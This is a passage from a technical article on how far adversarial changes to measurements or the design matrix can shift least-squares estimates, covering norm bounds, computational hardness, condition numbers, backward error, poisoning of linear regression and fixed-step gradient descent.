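In the line fit with p = ∞, the factor is √3 and the bounds are 10.01ε and about 17.3ε. The exact value, 14.38ε, is near the middle.

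The upper bound is exact when all the entries of u_min have the same magnitude, since a corner of the cube then points along u_min. The lower bound is nearly exact when one measurement accounts for almost all of the sensitivity. Suppose only one sensor measures the first unknown, with a weight of 0.01, while three other sensors measure the second unknown, each with a weight of 1. Then ‖A⁺‖ is 100, and the worst-case shift for p = ∞ is 100.005ε, while the upper bound is 200ε. The line fit falls between the two bounds. Its u_min is about (0.73, 0.02, −0.68), so two of the three measurements matter about equally and the third hardly matters, which makes the factor close to √2.

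For p below 2, the ℓp ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so the worst-case shift is at most ‖A⁺‖ε. It is at least n^(1/2−1/p)‖A⁺‖ε. In the line fit with p = 1, the worst-case shift is between 5.78ε and 10.01ε.

### One coefficient at a time

An experimenter who cares about a single number, such as the slope, can calculate its worst-case shift exactly for every p. Any linear combination of the unknowns changes by b₁δ₁ + … + bₙδₙ, where b is the matching combination of the rows of A⁺. The largest value of this sum over the lp ball is

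ε‖b‖_p*, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1

The norm with exponent p* is the dual norm of the lp norm. The dual of l1 is l∞, the dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual. Hölder's inequality shows that the sum cannot exceed ε‖b‖_p*, and the perturbation that reaches it has entries

δᵢ = ε · sign(bᵢ)|bᵢ|^(p*−1) / ‖b‖_p*^(p*−1)

For p = ∞, this formula changes every measurement by ε, with the same sign as its weight bᵢ. As p falls towards 1, the perturbation concentrates on the measurement with the largest weight.

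The row of A⁺ for the slope is (−5, 0, 5). Its largest entry is 5, its Euclidean length is 7.07 and its absolute values add up to 10. These three numbers are the limits on how far the slope can move, as multiples of ε. The table lists them with the limits for some other quantities in the line fit.

| Quantity | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| slope | 5 | 7.07 | 10 |
| intercept | 5.33 | 7.09 | 10.33 |
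| height of the line at t = 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| height of the line at t = 11 | 50.3 | 70.7 | 100.3 |
| slope and intercept together | 7.31 | 10.01 | 14.38 |

The overall figure can be a poor guide to individual coefficients. Arioli, Baboulin and Gratton (2004), in *Partial condition numbers for linear least squares problems*, give the example of satellite positioning, where the user wants three coordinates but the fit must also estimate quantities such as clock drift. They derive an exact formula for the sensitivity of any linear function of the solution, with perturbations measured in Euclidean and Frobenius norms. For selected coefficients, if only the measurements can change, the formula reduces to the norm of the rows of A⁺ for those coefficients. In one numerical example, they fit a cubic polynomial in 1/s to ten values and add random errors of about 10⁻⁸. The relative error is 2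 × 10⁻⁷ in the constant term and 10⁻⁴ in the cubic term, 500 times as large.

The same formula gives much better bounds on the full shift than ‖A⁺‖ does. The part of the shift along v_min is u_minᵀδ/σ_min, which can reach ε‖u_min‖_p*/σ_min. In the line fit with p = ∞ this is 14.378ε, so the largest full shift is at least that. The same limit can be computed for every other direction vᵢ, and the square root of the sum of all the squared limits is an upper bound, here 14.396ε. The exact value is 14.380ε. These bounds need only the singular value decomposition, and they are tight whenever one singular value is much smaller than the rest.

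We can find the exact worst-case shift by searching over directions. The largest shift along a unit vector w in the space of unknowns is ε‖(A⁺)ᵀw‖_p*, and the worst-case shift is the maximum of this over all w. With two unknowns, w depends on a single angle, which a computer can scan quickly for any p. For p = ∞, it needs to check at most n sign patterns instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, because the best sign for each measurement flips only once as w turns through half a circle. The exact value is therefore easy to compute for a straight-line fit to 300 points, but the number of patterns grows roughly like nᵐ⁻¹ with the number of unknowns m.

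### How hard the exact calculation is in general

With many unknowns, the exact calculation is intractable for every p above 2. Steinberg (2005) proved in *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization* that computing an induced norm is NP-hard whenever the input norm's exponent is larger than the output norm's. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Every matrix is the pseudoinverse of some design matrix, so the least-squares case is no easier than the general one.

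Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a short argument that finding the worst corner of the cube is NP-hard for p = ∞. They start from max-cut, a well-known NP-hard problem that asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The argument uses a matrix with one column per node and one row per link, where each row has 1 for one end of the link, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. A corner of the cube assigns +1 or −1 to every node, which divides the nodes into two groups. Multiplying the corner by the matrix gives ±2 for each link between the groups and 0 for each link within a group, so the squared length of the result is four times the number of links between the groups. Finding the corner that makes this length greatest therefore solves max-cut. They also showed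 that approximating the norm to within a certain small relative error is NP-hard.

A larger error is achievable, and researchers now know how large it has to be. The method is to look for weights μ₁, …, μₙ such that

‖A⁺δ‖² ≤ μ₁δ₁² + … + μₙδₙ² for every δ

In the cube no δᵢ² exceeds ε², so the squared shift is at most ε² times the sum of the weights. Finding the valid weights with the smallest sum is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. For p between 2 and ∞, the program minimises the p/(p − 2)-norm of μ instead of the sum. Setting every weight to ‖A⁺‖² is always valid and gives the Hölder bound, so the semidefinite bound is never worse.

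For lp balls with p ≥ 2, the bound on the squared shift is at most π/2 times the true maximum, so the bound on the shift itself is too large by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. This follows from a theorem in Nesterov's *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (1998), which covers the maximisation of quadratic forms under constraints that are convex in the squared variables. Steinberg improved the factor for the shift to 1/γ_p*, where γᵣ = (E|g|ʳ)^(1/r) for a standard normal random variable g. This factor is about 1.253 at p = ∞ and falls to 1 as p approaches 2.

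Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, then proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any factor smaller than this one. The next table compares this factor with the gap between the simple upper and lower bounds for 100 measurements.

| p | Hölder upper bound ÷ lower bound, n = 100 | Largest overestimate by the semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.106 |
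| 4 | 3.16 | 1.149 |
| ∞ | 10 | 1.253 |

These factors describe the worst possible matrix, and a given problem may be much easier. Steinberg proved that the semidefinite bound is exact when every entry of the matrix is nonnegative. In the line fit, reversing the signs of the slope and the last measurement makes every entry of A⁺ nonnegative without changing any of the norms, so the bound is exact. The best weights for p = ∞ are about 105.1, 3.4 and 98.2, which add up to 206.8, and the square root of that sum is 14.38. For nonnegative matrices, *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) gives a faster method than semidefinite programming.

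Budgets with p strictly between 1 and 2 are less well understood. The duality ‖A⁺‖_(p→2) = ‖(A⁺)ᵀ‖_(2→p*) turns the problem into one about norms from l2 to a higher exponent. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, give the best polynomial-time guarantee so far. For p = 4/3, which corresponds to p* = 4, their algorithm is accurate to within a factor of order m^(1/8), where m is the number of unknowns. The previous best was m^(1/6). They cite a 2012 result by Barak and colleagues that computing this norm to high precision is NP-hard. The same 2012 work rules out any constant factor in polynomial time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. A wide gap remains between constant factors and m^(1/8), and it is still open whether a polynomial-time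 algorithm can achieve a factor of m^c for every c > 0.

For matrices of moderate size, the overestimate is smaller than these exponents suggest. Steinberg extended the semidefinite bound to all pairs of exponents by interpolation and calculated that it overestimates by a factor of less than 2.5 for matrices with up to 100 rows and columns, and less than 9.5 for up to 100,000.

The difficulty also depends on how we measure the harm. If we measure it by the largest error in any one coefficient, the answer is easy to compute for every p, because it is the largest of the single-coefficient limits. In the line fit with p = ∞, it is 10.33ε. An lr norm with r above 2 but finite is much harder. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) shows that, with an l∞ budget, no efficient algorithm can approximate the answer within any constant factor unless P = NP. If we measure harm by the sum of the absolute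 errors, the best approximation factor for an l∞ budget is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but lies between 1.676 and 1.783. The proof that no efficient algorithm does better assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

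### Finding a bad perturbation by iteration

A semidefinite program gives an upper bound on the shift. For a lower bound we need an actual perturbation, and a simple iteration usually finds a good one. Start with any δ in the lp ball and repeat two steps:

1. Compute the shift A⁺δ, and then g = (A⁺)ᵀA⁺δ, which shows how strongly each measurement pushes the estimate in the direction of that shift.
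2. Replace δ by the perturbation in the lp ball that pushes hardest in that direction, using the single-coefficient formula with g in place of b.

*Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) calls the perturbation in step 2 a Hölder dual and uses it to turn solutions of the convex relaxation into actual vectors. For p = 2, the perturbation is g rescaled to length ε, and the iteration is the classical power method for the largest singular value. For p = ∞, the perturbation is ε times the signs of g. The vector g is the gradient of half the squared shift, so this step is the linear case of the sign-gradient attacks on nonlinear solvers.

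The shift never gets shorter, because the new δ moves the estimate at least as far in the old direction as the old δ did, and the total shift is at least as long as its component in that direction. More generally, the method in *How to compute hard-to-compute matrix norms* (2016) starts by rewriting a norm as a maximisation over a dual ball, and it gives good estimates of almost any matrix norm.

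Here are two rounds on the line fit with p = ∞ and ε = 1, starting from the poor choice δ = (1, 1, 1):

| Round | δ | Shift A⁺δ | Length | g | Next δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (5.33, 0.33, −4.67) | (1, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, −1) | (10.33, −10) | 14.38 | (105.1, 3.4, −98.2) | (1, 1, −1) |

The iteration reaches the worst corner in the first round and stays there in the second. Starting from any other corner also leads to this one, or to its opposite, in one round. The magnitudes of g in the second round equal the semidefinite weights. When the iteration stops at a corner (with ε = 1), these magnitudes always sum to the squared shift. If they are also valid weights, the upper bound equals the lower bound and the corner is the true maximum.

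The iteration can stop before it finds the largest shift. Suppose A⁺ has two columns, each of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees. The perturbation (1, −1) gives a shift of length 1 and g = (0.5, −0.5), which has the same signs as the perturbation, so the iteration stays there. The best perturbation, (1, 1), gives a shift of length 1.73. It is worth running the iteration from many random starting points, keeping the longest shift, and comparing it with an upper bound.

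### Matching the budget to the attacker

The norm should reflect what physically limits the attacker. An l∞ budget fits a system that rejects readings too far from their expected values, an l2 budget fits a jammer with limited energy, and an l1 budget fits an attacker with a fixed total to divide up, such as an amount of contaminant to add to chemical samples. Steinberg calls the l∞ version interval uncertainty and the l2 version ellipsoidal uncertainty, which is a natural way to model random errors.

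The choice of p strongly affects how much extra data helps. If the experimenter takes 100 measurements at each of the three times in the line fit, the worst-case shift falls a hundredfold for p = 1, from 7.31ε to 0.073ε, and tenfold for p = 2. For p = ∞ it stays at 14.38ε, because an attacker who can bias every reading by ε can also bias every average by ε.

In practice, the attacker's limit often differs from sensor to sensor. If the attacker can change measurement i by at most εᵢ, we multiply column i of A⁺ by εᵢ and use the l∞ result with a budget of 1. A sensor that the attacker cannot reach has εᵢ = 0. Securing the last sensor in the line fit would lower the worst-case shift from 14.38ε to 7.56ε, while securing the middle one would lower it only to 14.14ε.

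Some attackers can take over only a small number k of sensors. None of the lp norms describes this limit. If the attacker can set those readings to any value, the shift has no upper bound unless the affected columns of A⁺ are all zero. If each reading can change by at most ε, the maximum shift is the largest l∞ result over all sets of k sensors. For the line fit, this is 7.31ε with one sensor and 14.14ε with two, and controlling the third adds less than 2 per cent.

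An attacker may also face both a cap on each reading and a limit on total energy. The smaller of the worst-case shifts under each limit alone is a valid upper bound, but it may be larger than the true worst case because the perturbation that achieves it may violate the other limit. *Tight computationally efficient approximation of matrix norms with applications* (2022) gives efficiently computable upper bounds for a broad family of budgets that includes such combinations.

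## When the attacker can change the design matrix

An attacker who alters the recorded times in the line fit, and not just the readings, changes entries of A. The estimate no longer moves in proportion to the change, because A enters it through an inverse. The shift also depends on the measurements, so the attacker can't plan the best attack from A alone. For small changes, the worst-case shift still has an exact expression with two parts. One grows with the size of the estimate, and the other grows with the residual and contains the square of the pseudoinverse norm.

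### The first-order shift

Let E be the change in A, d the resulting shift of the estimate, and r = x − As* the residual of the clean fit. We assume that the columns of A are independent. The new estimate satisfies the new normal equations:

(A + E)ᵀ(A + E)(s* + d) = (A + E)ᵀx

If E is small, so is d, and we can drop every product of two small quantities. The terms AᵀAs* and Aᵀx cancel, because they are the two sides of the old normal equations. This leaves

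AᵀAd + AᵀEs* + EᵀAs* = Eᵀx

Moving EᵀAs* to the right turns Eᵀx into Eᵀr, and multiplying by (AᵀA)⁻¹ gives

d ≈ (AᵀA)⁻¹Eᵀr − A⁺Es*

The class notes *Generalizing the Condition number to Full Rank Least Squares* derive the same formula by differentiating the normal equations along a path A + tE while the measurements also change.

The term A⁺Es* arises because, with the altered matrix, the old estimate s* predicts As* + Es* instead of As*. The fit changes as if someone had subtracted Es* from the measurements. If E has norm η, then Es* has length at most η‖s*‖, so this term has length at most η‖s*‖/σ_min. This is the same bound as for a Euclidean attack on the measurements with a budget of η‖s*‖.

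The term (AᵀA)⁻¹Eᵀr has no counterpart in an attack on the measurements. Its size is at most η‖r‖/σ_min², since (AᵀA)⁻¹ has norm 1/σ_min². Suppose the attacker uses E = η(r/‖r‖)v_minᵀ. The original matrix maps v_min to σ_min u_min. The perturbation adds a vector of length η in the direction of the residual, which tilts the result by an angle of about η/σ_min. The residual was perpendicular to the range of A, but it now has a component of about ‖r‖η/σ_min along the tilted direction. The fit divides that component by σ_min again. The bound contains σ_min² because a small singular value both makes the range easier to tilt and amplifies the resulting component of the residual. If the model fits perfectly, the residual is zero and so is the term.

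### Grcar's condition numbers

In the worst case the two terms combine by Pythagoras. Grcar (2003), in *Optimal Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Least Squares*, proved that the largest first-order shift per unit of Frobenius norm of E is exactly

(1/σ_min) · √(‖s*‖² + ‖r‖²/σ_min²)

The proof by Arioli and colleagues splits E into a part whose columns lie in the range of A and a part whose columns are perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part can act on the residual, and only the part inside the range can act through A⁺Es*. The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to that of E, so the attacker must divide one budget between them. The best choice combines (r/‖r‖)v_minᵀ and −u_min(s*/‖s*‖)ᵀ, weighted in proportion to ‖r‖/σ_min² and ‖s*‖/σ_min respectively. Both terms move the estimate along v_min.

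The table gives the shift per unit of change for the line fit with s* = (1, 1), at three sizes of residual. The original measurements have a residual of norm 0.0245. Much noisier readings, such as 2.104, 1.592 and 2.304, would give a residual of norm 0.5.

| Norm of the residual | Any entry of A, Frobenius norm | Any entry of A, spectral norm | Recorded times only, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
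| 0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.0245 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 36.7 |

The values in the last column are lower because the first column of A consists of ones, which an attacker cannot falsify because they are not recorded data. If the fitted line were flat and passed exactly through the readings, changing the times slightly would have no effect.

With the noisier readings, a change of Frobenius norm 0.01 can move the estimate from (1, 1) to about (1.365, 0.636), although it alters no entry of A by more than 0.006. The first-order formula predicts a shift of 0.520, and the actual shift is 0.516. The attack is hard to detect from the residual, whose norm falls only from 0.500 to 0.497. To first order, that norm can change by at most η‖s*‖, with no amplification by 1/σ_min.

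By Grcar's formula, a change to the matrix can move the estimate further than an equal-sized change to the measurements when ‖s*‖² + ‖r‖²/σ_min² is greater than 1. A small estimate with a very good fit is therefore an exception to the view, quoted earlier, that changes to the matrix tend to matter much more. An attacker who can change both, under a single limit on the Frobenius norm of E and δ together, gains little. With a residual of 0.5, the figure for the line fit rises only from 52.0 to 53.0.

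The spectral norm of E, its largest singular value, has no such tidy formula. The square-root expression above is a lower bound on the largest shift per unit of spectral norm, and an upper bound is the plain sum

‖s*‖/σ_min + ‖r‖/σ_min²

These two numbers never differ by more than a factor of √2, so either is a good estimate. The true value depends on the direction of s*. When v_min is perpendicular to s*, the attacker can apply both pieces of the perturbation at full strength without raising its largest singular value, and the shift reaches the sum. This is very nearly the case in the line fit. For a line with intercept 1 and slope −1, however, s* is almost parallel to v_min, and the figure for a residual of 0.5 drops from 64.2 to about 52.

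Grcar conjectured in 2003 that the sum was always exact. Grcar (2010) disproved this in *Nuclear Norms of Rank 2 Matrices for Spectral Condition Numbers* with a small example whose relative condition number is 35.2, between the bounds of 32.5 and 40.9. The paper also credits the exact Frobenius formula to Geurts, who published a version of it in 1982.

### From Golub and Wilkinson to an exact answer

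The history explains why textbooks disagree about this problem. In 1965 Golub proposed solving least squares with orthogonal transformations of A, which avoid squaring κ because they don't form AᵀA. A year later Golub and Wilkinson derived the first error bound for changes in A, and it still contained κ². Van der Sluis later called this discovery "something of a shock". It meant that part of the sensitivity came from the problem itself and would remain with any algorithm. Wedin (1973) rederived the bound from pseudoinverse theory and gave a change to A that attains its leading term. Van der Sluis (1975) put the bound in geometric form, added a lower bound, and argued that κ² seldom matters in practice.

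That argument concerns relative errors. In relative terms, the upper bound on the sensitivity is

κ(1 + ‖r‖/(‖s*‖σ_min))

A second factor of κ appears only if the residual is not too small and s* lies mostly along directions that A stretches strongly, so that ‖As*‖ is close to σ_max‖s*‖. Van der Sluis considered such an s* unlikely when κ is large, because fitting divides each component of the data by its singular value, which tends to produce estimates along directions that A stretches weakly.

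Many references replace the expression by κ + κ² tan θ, where θ is the angle between x and the range of A. The class notes end with this version. It is valid but can be far too large. For the line fit with s* = (1, 1) and a residual of 0.5, both expressions give 111. If the slope is −1 instead, the original expression still gives 111, but the replacement gives about 2,150. Grcar compared over a dozen published bounds on a test problem with κ = 100. The bound in the manual of LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library, was 102 times the actual error, while Wedin's was within half a per cent of it.

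### A well-conditioned matrix with an ill-conditioned problem

An estimate can be unstable even when κ is small. Grcar gives an example with three measurements and two unknowns. A has rows (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), so its singular values are 1 and 0.5 and κ is 2. The measurements are 0, 0.002 and 1. The third row is all zeros, so the third measurement goes entirely into the residual. The estimate is (0, 0.004).

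The attacker now changes the zero in the bottom right corner of A to 0.001. This gives the second unknown a tiny influence on the third measurement, which is 500 times as large as the second measurement. The estimate doubles to (0, 0.008). The relative condition number is about 1,002, so a small relative change in A can cause a relative change about a thousand times as large in the estimate.

More generally, the relative condition number is at least κ/cos θ. If the measurements are nearly perpendicular to the range of A, the problem is ill-conditioned however small κ is. An experimenter who checks only κ before collecting data will miss this, since θ depends on the data.

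The absolute figures are much less alarming. The largest shift per unit of change is about 4, and the estimate moved by only 0.004. Whether that matters depends on how the estimate is used. The attack succeeds if, for example, the second unknown is a concentration with a safe limit of 0.006, but it has no practical effect if any value below 0.1 counts as zero.

### Where the first-order analysis ends

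The formulas so far assume that E is small compared with σ_min, because σ_min is the distance, in spectral norm, from A to the nearest matrix with dependent columns. Subtracting σ_min u_min v_minᵀ from A gives such a matrix, since it sets the smallest singular value to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the line fit, a change of norm 0.0999 is enough to make the columns dependent. An attacker who can alter only the times needs a change of norm 0.141, which is (0.1, 0, −0.1) and makes all three times equal.

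Just short of that point, estimates can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the readings at times 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, which lie exactly on the line with intercept 1 and slope 1. If the attacker changes the times to 1 − h, 1 and 1 + h, the slope becomes 0.1/h and the intercept 2 − 0.1/h. The estimate (intercept, slope) is (0, 2) at h = 0.05 and (−98, 100) at h = 0.001. At h = 0 the columns coincide, and the shortest solution is (1, 1), the original estimate. The error therefore grows without limit as h shrinks from 0.1 towards 0, but is zero at h = 0.

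When A is rank-deficient, however, an arbitrarily small change can produce an arbitrarily large estimate. Let z be any nonzero vector that A maps to zero, and suppose the attacker adds xzᵀ to A. Grcar points out that z/‖z‖² then fits the measurements perfectly. The change has norm ‖x‖‖z‖ and the new solution has length 1/‖z‖. Shrinking z therefore makes the change smaller and the solution larger, so no finite condition number can describe this behaviour. With all three times equal to 1, for example, adding a matrix of norm 0.005 can produce the estimate (500, −500).

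For changes with η below σ_min there is a bound that needs no approximation. Lawson and Hanson published it in 1974, and in absolute terms it is

‖d‖ ≤ (‖s*‖ + ‖r‖/σ_min) · η/(σ_min − η)

For small η, this bound is approximately η times the sum from the spectral-norm estimate. It goes to infinity as η approaches σ_min. In the line fit with a residual of 0.5, the bound is 0.71 at η = 0.01, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.64. At η = 0.05, halfway to rank deficiency, the bound is 6.4, twice the first-order estimate. Estimators that allow for an uncertain A from the start belong with the other defences.

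For square systems, 1/κ is the relative distance to the nearest singular matrix, so a well-conditioned matrix is far from singular. Grcar notes that this relationship appears to fail for least squares and leaves open whether some version of it still holds. In the example with κ = 2, the nearest rank-deficient matrix is 0.5 away, yet a change of 0.001 doubled the estimate.

Some neural networks contain a layer that solves an optimisation problem whose matrix the network computes from its input. *Beyond NaN* (2022) describes an attack that searches for an input that makes this matrix rank-deficient, so that the solver fails and returns "not a number". The attack worked more reliably when it aimed for a matrix with a row or column of zeros than when it aimed for the original matrix with its smallest singular value removed. Rebuilding the matrix after removing a singular value involves multiplications,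 and their rounding errors can make it nonsingular again.

### The cheapest change that produces a chosen estimate

So far the attacker has had a budget and wanted the largest shift. Suppose instead that the attacker has chosen a target ŝ and wants the smallest E that makes ŝ the least-squares estimate. Numerical analysts call the size of this E the optimal backward error and use it to assess computed solutions. A solution with a tiny backward error exactly solves a problem very close to the intended one, which is often all one can ask of an algorithm.

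One simple attack adds r̂ŝᵀ/‖ŝ‖² to A, where r̂ = x − Aŝ is the residual at the target ŝ. This makes the target fit perfectly, and the change has norm ‖r̂‖/‖ŝ‖. But the target only has to be the best fit, which can take a much smaller change. If it is enough to shift the predictions and leave the old residual in place, the norm is ‖A(ŝ − s*)‖/‖ŝ‖. This is the norm of the change to the measurements that would produce the same shift, divided by the length of the target.

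The true minimum remained unknown until 1995, when Waldén, Karlson and Sun proved that for a nonzero target the smallest Frobenius norm μ satisfies

μ² = ‖r̂‖²/‖ŝ‖² + min(0, λ)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of AAᵀ − r̂r̂ᵀ/‖ŝ‖². The first term is the squared cost of a perfect fit, and a negative λ is the saving from settling for the best fit. The smallest spectral norm is at most μ and at least μ/√2, which is where the factor of √2 in Grcar's condition numbers comes from.

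The formula involves an n × n eigenvalue problem, which is expensive when there are many measurements. Grcar proved that for targets close to s* the cost approaches

‖(‖r‖²I + ‖s*‖²AᵀA)^(−1/2) AᵀA(ŝ − s*)‖

For a target one unit away along v_min, this is 1 divided by the Frobenius condition number, or 0.0192 for the line fit with a residual of 0.5. Grcar derived the condition number as the limiting ratio of the distance to a target to the smallest change that reaches it.

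Replacing r and s* by r̂ and ŝ, and AᵀA(ŝ − s*) by Aᵀr̂, gives the Karlson–Waldén estimate, which someone who does not know the true solution can still compute. Hallman (2026), in *A Variational Equation and Lower Bound for the Linear Least-Squares Backward Error*, reviews what is known about its accuracy. The true cost is never below the estimate and never more than √2 times as large. With q = r̂/‖ŝ‖, the exact cost is the smallest nonnegative solution of

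μ² = qᵀA(AᵀA + (‖q‖² − μ²)I)⁻¹Aᵀq

and setting μ to zero on the right-hand side gives the square of the estimate.

The next table applies this analysis to the line fit with a residual of 0.5. Each target lowers the intercept and raises the slope by the same amount.

| Target | Through the measurements | Through A, exact | Karlson–Waldén estimate | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.014 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
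| (0, 2) | 0.141 | 0.0256 | 0.0255 | 0.0275 |
| (−9, 11) | 1.41 | 0.0837 | 0.0685 | 0.275 |

Moving the line to (0, 2) takes a change to A about a fifth as large as the change needed in the measurements. The difference grows for distant targets, because the required change to the measurements increases in proportion to the distance while the required change to A levels off. Any target in this direction, however far away, can be reached with a change to A of about 0.1 or less, since a change of that size makes A rank-deficient. The first-order formula doesn't account for this limit, and for the last target it gives more than three times the change to A that is needed.

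Much of the work since 1995 has aimed to make the calculation fast enough to use in deciding when an iterative solver should stop. The solvers LSQR and LSMR use the upper bound ‖Aᵀr̂‖/‖r̂‖. For the first target in the table this is 0.0040, about one and a half times the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches it. Hallman notes that this and two similar bounds can all be too large at once, by a factor that depends on κ. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on randomised algorithms, describes a faster version of the Karlson–Waldén estimate that replaces A with a sketch, a much shorter matrix made from random combinations of the rows of A.

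The sketched estimate can fall on either side of the true cost. Hallman derived one that is always a lower bound, from the formula

μ = max over unit vectors p of 2|pᵀAᵀq| / (‖Ap + q‖ + ‖Ap − q‖)

Any p gives a valid lower bound, and a sketch of A helps to find a good one. Hallman intended the bound for stopping rules, but a defender also needs a lower bound, because it guarantees that no attacker can produce the target with a smaller change. In the line fit with the target (0.9, 1.1), using v_min for p gives a bound about 1 per cent below the size of the smallest change that produces the target.

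### Poisoned linear systems

These formulas describe the best possible attack. *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Linear System Solvers from a Data Poisoning Perspective* (2024) studies attackers who search numerically for a change to the matrix, within a budget, to make the resulting solution predict badly on separate test data. In label-guided perturbation, the attacker knows the measurements and maximises the prediction error directly. In unconditioning perturbation, the attacker does not know them and maximises the condition number of the altered matrix instead. Both attacks use gradient steps, with a projection that keeps the change within the budget.

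All solvers that run until they converge compute the same estimate, so switching between them does not make the estimate less sensitive to an attack. That sensitivity comes from A and x.

In the line fit with a residual of 0.5, an attacker who knows the measurements can shift the estimate by 36.7 per unit of change to the times, provided the change is small. The most effective change moves the middle time one way and the outer times the other. An attacker who only tries to raise κ moves the outer times towards each other, which shifts the estimate by 10.0 per unit. Knowing the measurements therefore makes a small change almost four times as effective. With a budget near 0.14, however, the second attacker can make the times almost equal, and the estimate can become enormous.

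An attacker who knows the measurements can make any change that an attacker without them could make, so a perfect label-guided attack would do at least as much damage on its own objective, prediction error. A gradient search, however, may miss the best change. Prediction error can also stay small on test data that resemble the training data, even when the coefficients have moved a long way.

Poisoning research has mostly looked at a different attack, in which the attacker can't alter existing rows but can add new ones. For a single new row a with reading x₀, the shift is exactly

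d = (AᵀA)⁻¹a(x₀ − aᵀs*)/(1 + aᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹a)

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* uses this formula to find the best row in closed form when the attacker wants to change one coefficient and the combined length of a and x₀ is limited. With s* = (1, 1) and a limit of 0.1, the best row for the line fit raises the slope by 0.43. This row is equivalent to a reading of −0.54 at time 0.07 with a weight of 0.09. The problem is harder when the attacker also wants to keep the other coefficients unchanged, and the paper solves it with a semidefinite relaxation. The paper also studies rank-one changes to the existing matrix, which include altering a single entry, column or row. For these changes, its method is only guaranteed to find a critical point, which may not be the best attack.

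Later work has extended the study of added rows to estimators that penalize large coefficients. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, let the attacker choose categories as well as numbers, which makes the search partly combinatorial. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, report that only toy versions of that problem could be solved to proven optimality, so larger attacks rely on a heuristic. They also describe a 2026 study by Suvak and colleagues, whose attacks on linear regression did more damage than an earlier benchmark method. Without proof of optimality, an attack found by heuristic search gives defenders only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

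A single poisoned row can be enough to force a chosen prediction on a test input. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers an attacker who adds one row along a random direction and later adds a matching patch to the test input. The paper proves that this works with high probability against penalized linear regression, provided the row is strong enough.

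*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) works out how the coefficients align with a poison signal that many rows share. As a defense, it proposes a test on the spectrum of the raw data that can detect such a signal before training. The analysis does not cover subtler poisons, and there is no shared signal to detect when the attacker adds only one row.

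## Solvers that stop after a fixed number of steps

For large problems, calculating A⁺ takes too much computation, so software usually approaches the least-squares estimate in small steps. An iteration-limited solver takes a fixed number T of steps and returns its current estimate. For gradient descent, the simplest such solver, the largest shift an attacker can cause has an exact formula. This shift is well below ε‖A⁺‖ when T is small and increases towards it as T grows. A solver's Lipschitz constant is the smallest C such that the output never moves by more than C times the change in the measurements. For solvers that also apply a penalty, we usually have only upper bounds on this constant, and some published bounds are far too large.

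### Gradient descent in each singular direction

Gradient descent starts from s₀ = 0 and repeats

s_{t+1} = s_t + μAᵀ(x − As_t)

where μ is the step size. To see what T steps do, we follow the component of s_t along one right singular vector vᵢ, which we write as c_t. The update becomes

c_{t+1} = (1 − μσᵢ²)c_t + μσᵢ² · (uᵢᵀx/σᵢ)

The last factor, uᵢᵀx/σᵢ, is the component of the least-squares estimate along vᵢ. Each step therefore replaces c_t by a weighted average of c_t and its final value, and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − μσᵢ². Since c₀ = 0, T steps give

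c_T = [(1 − (1 − μσᵢ²)^T)/σᵢ] · uᵢᵀx

Numerical analysts call 1 − (1 − μσᵢ²)^T the filter factor of direction i. It is the fraction of the least-squares value that the solver has reached in that direction after T steps. The output is still a linear function of x, so the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |filter factor|/σᵢ over all i. If μ is below 2/σ_max², every filter factor tends to 1 as T grows, and the constant tends to 1/σ_min = ‖A⁺‖. Above that limit the solver diverges. In the line fit, a step size 5 per cent above the limit gives a Lipschitz constant of about 5,600 after 100 steps.

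A common step size is μ = 1/σ_max². The table shows the Lipschitz constant for the line fit with this step size, and the solver's output for noiseless measurements of a line with intercept 1 and slope −1.

| Steps | Lipschitz constant | Output for the line (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | (0.01, −0.02) |
| 100 | 1.53 | (0.15, −0.15) |
| 1,000 | 8.11 | (0.81, −0.81) |
| at convergence | 10.01 | (1, −1) |

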